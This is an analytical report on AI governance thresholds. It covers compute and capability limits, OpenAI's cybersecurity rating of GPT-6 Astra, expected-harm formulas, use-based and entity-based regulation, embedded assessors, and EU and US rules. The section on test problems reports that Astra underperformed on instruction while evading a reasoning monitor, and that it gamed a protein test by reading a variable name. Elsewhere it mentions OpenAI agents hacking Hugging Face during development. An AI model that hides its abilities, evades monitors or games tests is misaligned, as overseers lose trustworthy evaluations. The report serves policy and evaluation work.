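Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even the high estimates for every campaign.

Puri compared these results with five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each used more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A single academic biology experiment used enough computing power to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt a lot of normal business and research.

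The study measures the computing power an attacker needs to run a model, whereas the European and American thresholds measure the computing power a developer used to train it. But the models in the study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, would also fall below a training threshold. By the approximation above, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

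Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that such small models are good enough to carry out the campaigns, although one experiment found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are also meant mainly for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, not for fraud and disinformation. The study is strong evidence against using compute to prevent every harmful use of AI, but weaker evidence against using it to find the models most likely to have new abilities.

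### A first filter or a measure of risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with each year's models and an index that combines several measures of risk.

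Heim and Koessler replied that this critique misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they think regulators should use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. A developer's obligations would then depend on tests of its model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) also defends compute as a first filter, though Heim co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent support.

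Hooker's warning that fixed thresholds would go out of date has held up well. OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came mostly from post-training, which Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out of the count. Their advice was reasonable in 2024, when post-training was a tiny share of total compute, but the broader European count now looks like the better choice. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to get around has also weakened, since distillation lets a company use less compute to reach a capability that another company already has.

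A compute threshold can still work as a first filter, but mainly for new dangerous abilities, which will probably appear first in models from large training runs. A company at the frontier can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, and it has a strong incentive to spend what it saves through better methods on a more capable model. Models trained with less compute may reach similar abilities within a year or so, and a fixed threshold will miss them.

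Mistakes matter more in a ban than in a filter, and a ban would also have to keep getting stricter. Suppose a government banned training above 10^26 FLOP and wanted to hold capability at that level. At Epoch AI's central rate, it would have to lower the limit to 6.3 × 10^24, the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model above, after about 14 months. After three years, the limit would have to be 10^23, the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of a ban, accepts that they would probably also have to restrict research on better training methods for the ban to last more than a few months.

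## Can regulators measure capability and draw the line there?

A compute threshold can identify models for closer examination, but examiners still need to know what to look for and which results should matter. A capability threshold is a tested level of ability above which a duty or limit applies. Setting one means naming a harmful outcome, building tests for the abilities someone would need to cause it, choosing the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and deciding which duty or limit then applies.

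Most existing capability thresholds are in safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies commit to precautions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* explains why companies settled on capability as a compromise between risk and compute. A limit on risk itself would be closer to what people care about, but AI developers lack the long records of failures that aviation regulators use to set such limits, for example an accepted chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk.

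### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of all four steps. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the harms: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. A malicious user could cause these with the model's help, or the model could cause them by acting without authorisation.

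For the second step, OpenAI combined public tests, private tests and open-ended trials. On a public test of working out how programs function without their source code, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 private challenges, nearly all based on flaws the software's makers did not yet know about, Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one.

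In the open-ended trials, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through a web browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

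The third step is to decide whether the model has reached a given level. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on previously unknown flaws) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. There is no test score that determines whether a model meets this description. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that amounts to "many" systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

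OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring Astra and similar models adds roughly 20% to the computation they use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after several weeks of delays to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later but initially limited the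 most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

The threshold therefore made OpenAI spend time and money, but it did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards, and it can change the rules. Its first framework, from 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the 2025 revision dropped this limit and left open the possibility of releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical result.

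### A common threshold based on expected harm

Because each company writes its own thresholds, similar models can trigger different duties. In one test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out the same month, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anthropic restricted that model even though its framework no longer contained a cyber threshold that would have required it to.

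Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds for every company, with stricter ones still allowed. For cyber and biological misuse they start from expected harm:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion of harm a year. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% chance of success, which was the model's success rate on the simulated network. This adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion of harm.

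The researchers add up the extra harm from ten types of attack and get $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers. They then multiply this figure by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model.

| Type of release | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
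| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is $1 billion, which comes from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay below it, a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

These figures illustrate the method but are too weak to base a law on. Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors themselves and adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage. That damage could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, not a year's total. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion.

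More fundamentally, the total hardly depends on the test. A model that never completed the network attack would still add $49.9 billion by this method, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other low-skill crime. Taken literally, the calculation would rule out public access to models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

A model would cross the lowest level of the proposed cyber threshold once it could complete the whole network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using 100 million tokens per attempt and fixed software. No model had done so before 2026. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws independently and breaking into well-protected targets. The threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures.

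Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of meeting it in ten attempts. Ten failures in ten attempts would also prove little, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. A regulator could fix this by requiring more attempts and a minimum success rate.

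### Why biology has no number yet

Companies use fairly similar wording for the lower level of biological capability, which concerns helping people with limited expertise or resources make known weapons. However, researchers lack the data to check estimates of the biological risk. They can compare estimates of cyberattacks with records of real ones, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all expert guesses.

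Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. The chance of completing all of them can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest. Better planning advice therefore helps an attacker little if obtaining, stabilising or spreading the agent remains very difficult. Existing tests mostly measure planning and laboratory troubleshooting, and none that the researchers reviewed specifically measures the ability to spread an agent. The researchers warn that laboratory automation is already making the physical stages easier.

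Trials by Anthropic come closest to testing the whole process. People scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols with help from Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise, and outsiders can't repeat the trials to check.

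The researchers therefore describe how a future threshold could work, but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the difficult physical stages, though nobody has yet collected these estimates. A simulation would then combine the estimates and their uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if it could plausibly double the chance of a successful attack.

People also disagree about what similarly worded thresholds mean. Anthropic has a higher threshold for significant help with new kinds of weapons. The company has said that "many models already" meet this threshold if it is read literally, and that it will probably rewrite the definition.

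### What can go wrong with the tests

Because developers can test only models that already exist, a capability threshold can block release or further training, but it can't prevent the first model from acquiring the ability. OpenAI's August announcement followed a few days of new results from a model it had already trained to that level. Testing intermediate versions helps, and OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. But an intermediate version that crosses the threshold is already dangerous if someone steals it or it escapes control.

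A test result can also become outdated without any change to the model. On the simulated network attack, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed limit makes companies' results comparable, but attackers can use more tokens. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Regulators could also require safeguards as soon as a company can't rule out an ability, as OpenAI did with Astra.

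Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. On one set of biology questions, Astra scored 63%, below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a guide. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI also tests "helpful-only" versions, which it has not trained to refuse. On two difficult tests of biological prediction, these versions did about as well as the normal model, so refusals probably didn't lower the normal model's scores much on those tests.

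Deliberate underperformance is more worrying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide an ability, but not that it has done so in a real test.

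One response is to fine-tune the model briefly on good answers to similar tasks, which should bring out an ability that it has but isn't using. This works only where testers have good answers to train on, and they may not have them for tasks beyond any human expert.

Some high scores are misleading too. In one of the tasks behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI suspected that old flaws in the training data had inflated the score, so it built a private version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol. In a protein test, some intermediate versions of Astra inferred that only one of five candidates was correct from a variable name containing "single_true".

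Tests also become less useful once models reach the maximum score. A full score can still prove that a model has crossed the level the test was built for, but it can't show how far beyond that level the model is. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used for its High cyber level and is considering retiring two of the four it uses for biology.

Companies have reasons to influence scores in both directions. High scores on general benchmarks attract customers, which encourages companies to train on similar tasks. Companies also have a reason to test dangerous abilities less thoroughly, because a low score could spare them expensive duties. Keeping a test private makes it harder to train for the questions, but outsiders can't check a result if only the company has the test.

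Independent evaluators can run their own tests, as Irregular did, if they get enough time and access. Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model during long tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors from four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

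The last obstacle is the lack of a good scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that current measures can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. Someone who gets six answers right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73% because its formula assumes a particular curve, but other curves can fit the data as well. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. If equal steps on that scale were equal steps in ability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

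This matters less for thresholds, because a rule that covers every model above a certain level requires only a reliable ranking. A rule about how fast models improve also requires the distances between models to be meaningful.

### Specific dangers or general capability?

A regulator could set the line at a specific dangerous ability, at a score on a general index, or at a certain distance behind the best model. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the state of the art.

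| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | What it restricts unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific ability, such as completing a network attack | Any tested model with that ability, even a specialised one | Dangers for which nobody has built a test | Defenders and researchers who need the ability |
| A score on a general index | Every broadly capable model, including those with untested abilities | Specialised models with low overall scores | Nearly all uses of strong models |
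| Within a year of the best model | The current leaders, without a number to update | Older models that are still dangerous | Leading models that prove safe |

Thresholds for specific capabilities are better than a general capability score for choosing safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, and each rating required different precautions. A general score would not have shown these differences. It could still be useful for deciding when to run the specific tests, because it reflects improvements in training methods that a compute threshold misses. But regulators would have the score only after training.

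The relative definition only requires ranking models. A rule could cover any model that scores at least as high as the best model from a year earlier. Such a rule can't cap capability, because the threshold rises whenever the best model improves. It also covers a wider range of ability when progress speeds up.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of general thresholds. Developers would judge when a model had reached a threshold partly by how well it predicts text. OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should be.

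### Why AI research is a hard case

Companies already test models for skill at AI research, which looks like a specific ability. A model with this skill can also help build models that are better at everything else, including hacking and biology, so a threshold on it is partly a threshold on general progress.

Anterola and colleagues could not trace a particular path from this skill to harm, so they based their threshold on the speed of progress. Anthropic's framework refers to a doubling of the normal rate, and OpenAI's to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. The researchers show that the two can be equivalent. A year at double speed adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of progress, and three months at five times the speed add (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either. Anterola and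 colleagues propose the fivefold version as a minimum for all three companies.

They applied it to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. The model did not cross the line, which would take a gain of about 20 points in three months.

This threshold depends on distances between scores, so the choice of scale matters a great deal. The sevenfold acceleration that METR found in OpenAI's pretraining loss would be well over a fivefold threshold. Neither measure can separate the contribution of automated research from that of extra chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause. That is a fair defence of the threshold as a warning, but the warning would come late, because a company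 that had sustained the rate for three months would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the ordinary rate.

Testing the skill directly could give an earlier warning. OpenAI tests whether models can fix bugs in research experiments, write faster code for its chips, train small models, improve existing ones and win data-science competitions. Astra solved 78% of real research problems that had taken experienced staff hours or days, but OpenAI still considers this below its High level. That rating depends on Astra not having hidden any ability, so it is less certain than the Critical rating in cybersecurity, where Astra demonstrated working attacks.

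Deciding what should happen when a model crosses the threshold is as difficult as deciding where to set it. Debugging and writing efficient code are ordinary engineering skills, so withholding them would make the model much less useful to customers. It also would not affect the most important user, the AI company itself, which can use the model for research without releasing it. A threshold for AI research would therefore have to restrict internal use, and some proposals for slowing progress would cap the models that companies may use this way. Without such a limit, a model that crossed the threshold could speed up the development of its successors, leaving regulators less time to test each one for other capabilities.

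## Should rules attach to uses or companies instead of models?

Compute and capability thresholds attach legal duties to models. Use-based regulation would instead attach duties to what people do with a model, and entity-based regulation would attach them to the company that develops it. Supporters of both alternatives want the law to depend less on measuring what a model can do.

A criminal might use a general-purpose model to find a way into a hospital's network, then lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The law could place duties on the criminal, the hospital, the model's developer, or a deployer (a business that built the model into the product the criminal used).

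### The case for regulating uses

Whether a request is dangerous often depends on facts outside the model. A criminal and a security firm hired by a hospital might ask for exactly the same help breaking into the hospital's network, and no test of the model can show which of them has permission. Breaking into a network without permission is already a crime, so a court could convict the criminal without deciding how capable the model was.

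Existing regulators also know the places where harm occurs. A health regulator knows which hospital systems can't go offline, while a new AI agency would have to learn this. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a review that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that agencies may already have the powers to deal with some AI risks. They recommend that developers report harmful incidents and that the government share these reports with agencies that know the field. Reports of attacks on hospitals could then show which powers the agencies lack.

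Protecting the hospital also helps no matter which model the criminal uses. Safeguards on one company's product do nothing if the criminal switches to a downloaded model, but a well-defended network can resist attacks made with either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more protection than developers can provide by aligning models or limiting their spread. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected protection and say it "must become central". For a hospital, resilience could mean offline copies of patient records and a practised routine for treating people without computers.

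Kapoor and colleagues don't propose relying on use-based rules alone. They argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They criticise both technologists who expect superintelligence to remove this limit and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. By similar reasoning, a health regulator would ask what prevents hospitals from installing security patches quickly.

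However, resilience costs money. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* notes that large companies can spend heavily on cyber defence, while organisations with fewer resources will find it much harder to use AI to defend themselves. A law that only required better security would not give a small hospital the staff to achieve it.

### Where use-based rules fall short

Another prohibition adds little in this case because the criminal has already decided to break the law, especially if the criminal works from a country that won't cooperate with the police. Even a successful prosecution comes after the hospital has turned patients away. Duties on the hospital and the deployer are more useful because both will usually obey them, but the criminal can avoid the deployer by running an open-weight model.

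Some dangers also arise before there is any product to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training may give a model a tendency to deceive, which its users will generally be unable to detect. It would make little sense to rely on rules for users if the model might blackmail or defraud them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model sabotages its successor. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during development, so tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack. If similar agents attacked a hospital during development, there would be no customer or deployer to regulate.

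Use-based rules can also impose duties on many businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that aimed to prevent discrimination by AI. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk-management plans and impact assessments. The duties applied to AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as jobs. The bill also covered minor choices that led to a final decision, so a company that used a chatbot to help draft a job advertisement might have needed both documents. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same basic framework.

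Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such paperwork would discourage businesses from adopting AI and leave senior managers to decide how to use it. Businesses usually discover the best uses of a new general technology through widespread experimentation, which central control would hinder. This is a strong objection to HB 1709 but a weaker one to use-based regulation in general, because much of the burden came from how the bill defined a decision. A law that covered only final decisions about loans or jobs would affect far fewer activities. Hacking is harder to regulate this way. Almost any deployer of a strong coding model could have a customer who misuses it, so thousands of deployers would have to assess a danger that only the developer can properly investigate.

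### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the main rules for frontier AI to large developers, because they argue that no property of a model is a good trigger for legal duties. Compute has the weaknesses described above, and they warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. It is also hard to say what counts as a new model when companies constantly adjust and combine their existing models and add software to them.

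They then argue that some of the most serious risks aren't properties of a single model. A foreign government might steal the secret of a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. In the hospital case, someone at the developer might have switched off the monitor that should have flagged the criminal's requests. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if one is a capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a weak model that has it.

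Ball and Ramakrishnan find a precedent for regulating companies in finance. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can suddenly become risky if its procedures fail. American regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships. AI services are more like banking because developers keep changing them and have to keep watching for new attacks.

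Their last premise is practical. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, and the list changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The sample law in their paper would cover anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

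This trigger still relies partly on a definition of general capability. The sample law counts only research meant to produce models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". That wording is as vague as some of the definitions of AGI discussed above, but this matters less here because few companies spend $1 billion on AI, and most of those that do are plainly trying to build general models.

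A company covered by the law could face duties ranging from publishing information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, but they show how a company-level duty could avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or selling. It would also report any major decision likely to raise capability substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

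Regulating the company makes it easier to decide who has duties, but most of the difficulty of measuring capability remains. The regulator would still have to judge whether the company had tested for the right abilities and whether its safeguards worked. In the hospital case, the developer would have to look for hacking ability and report it, and the law would still need to specify which precautions each level of ability requires.

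### Small companies with powerful models

A company-level trigger can miss a small developer with a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example, and they caution against measuring company size in the usual ways, such as by number of employees. By that standard, even Anthropic and OpenAI could look fairly small, while a huge company in another industry could face frontier rules just for trying out AI.

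Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids part of this objection because it counts only spending on AI. A supermarket chain that experimented with chatbots would not qualify, but DeepSeek might not either. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, so whether it qualified would depend on the rest of its AI spending. A developer might also divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking law already has tests for whether companies are under common control.

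They take the spread of dangerous abilities to smaller developers more seriously and admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may have or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they favour making critical infrastructure more resilient, at least if dangerous abilities spread widely.

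Bommasani and colleagues would choose a threshold to suit the purpose of each rule. They describe four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact after release. A rule meant to spare start-ups could use company size, while a rule against misuse could use tests of the relevant dangerous ability. A threshold also has to be measurable by the time the rule applies, so the number of users can't determine who has duties before release. Outsiders should be able to check the figure too, because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may not comply.

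Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute at most as a first filter. Some laws, such as California's SB 53, combine a compute trigger with a company trigger, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have started to let outside assessors work inside the company, which gives some idea of how entity-based oversight could operate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check training processes and safety commitments as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

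Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

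Anthropic has made extensive use of its right to redact. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public learned of that doubt because METR had access, but cannot check much of METR's reasoning about the acceleration.

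OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the tasks of the four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's.

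OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but outsiders won't see them. The restriction on internal models matters because the chance to examine models before release is one of the main advantages of company-level oversight.

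Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

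Gyges criticizes METR's role at Anthropic more broadly, arguing that METR has too few staff to supervise the company, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A law could solve the last problem by making access compulsory and letting a regulator choose the assessors. Finding enough qualified people without those social ties would be harder, since the field is small.

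These assessors would probably do little to prevent the hospital attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on what customers do. The assessments would be more relevant if one of OpenAI's own agents attacked the hospital.

### What each approach leaves unrestricted

| Approach | Who has duties in the hospital case | What it leaves unrestricted |
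|---|---|---|
| Model-based | The developer, if the model is above the threshold | Models below the threshold, even when many of them work together as one system |
| Use-based | The criminal, the hospital and the deployer | Training and internal use, before there is a product |
| Entity-based | The developer, if it spends enough on AI | Smaller developers, and what people do with downloaded copies |

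A government could reasonably combine these approaches because they leave different gaps. Duties on companies suit dangers that arise inside the few frontier developers, where rules for users can't help. Criminal law and better-protected hospitals are still necessary once similar abilities are available outside those companies.

Neither alternative necessarily limits how good a model may become at breaking into networks. Under a purely use-based law, a developer could keep improving that ability, and the law would punish whoever misused it. An entity-based law that required only disclosure would also let the developer continue, as long as it reported what it found. Legislators could require large developers to limit their models' capabilities, but the regulator would then need a reliable way to measure those capabilities.

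## What have governments required instead of a cap?

No major government has legally limited how capable a general-purpose model may be. Governments have mostly told large developers to test their models, protect them from theft, publish their safety policies and report accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks.

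The regimes differ more over what happens when those precautions are not enough. A government might want to stop a company from training a model, releasing it, or letting particular people use it. Most existing powers concern release and use.

### The European Union

The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. General-purpose models did not fit that scheme, so the final Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter on them.

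Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this tier, based on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users. Once a model is in the tier, its developer must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against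 theft.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter requires developers to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

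The Code also contains the closest thing to a capability limit in the European rules. A company that signs it defines tiers for each risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable. The company promises to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. However, it sets these limits itself, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already did in their own frameworks.

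The Commission could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand information, test models itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

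The Commission can block a model this way, but it normally does so after release, and developers do not need permission to launch. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that an American company trains and uses only for its own research.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that left the Act's 10^25 threshold and main duties on model developers unchanged. The main proposal was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The Commission also proposed that its AI Office should supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model whenever the same company makes both.

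CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. State laws focus on catastrophes, usually defined as at least 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, while the EU's rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### A reporting order and a vetoed bill

The first American rule for frontier models mainly required companies to report what they were doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model above 10^26 FLOP had to report the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The government could not block the training run, and the reporting duty lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

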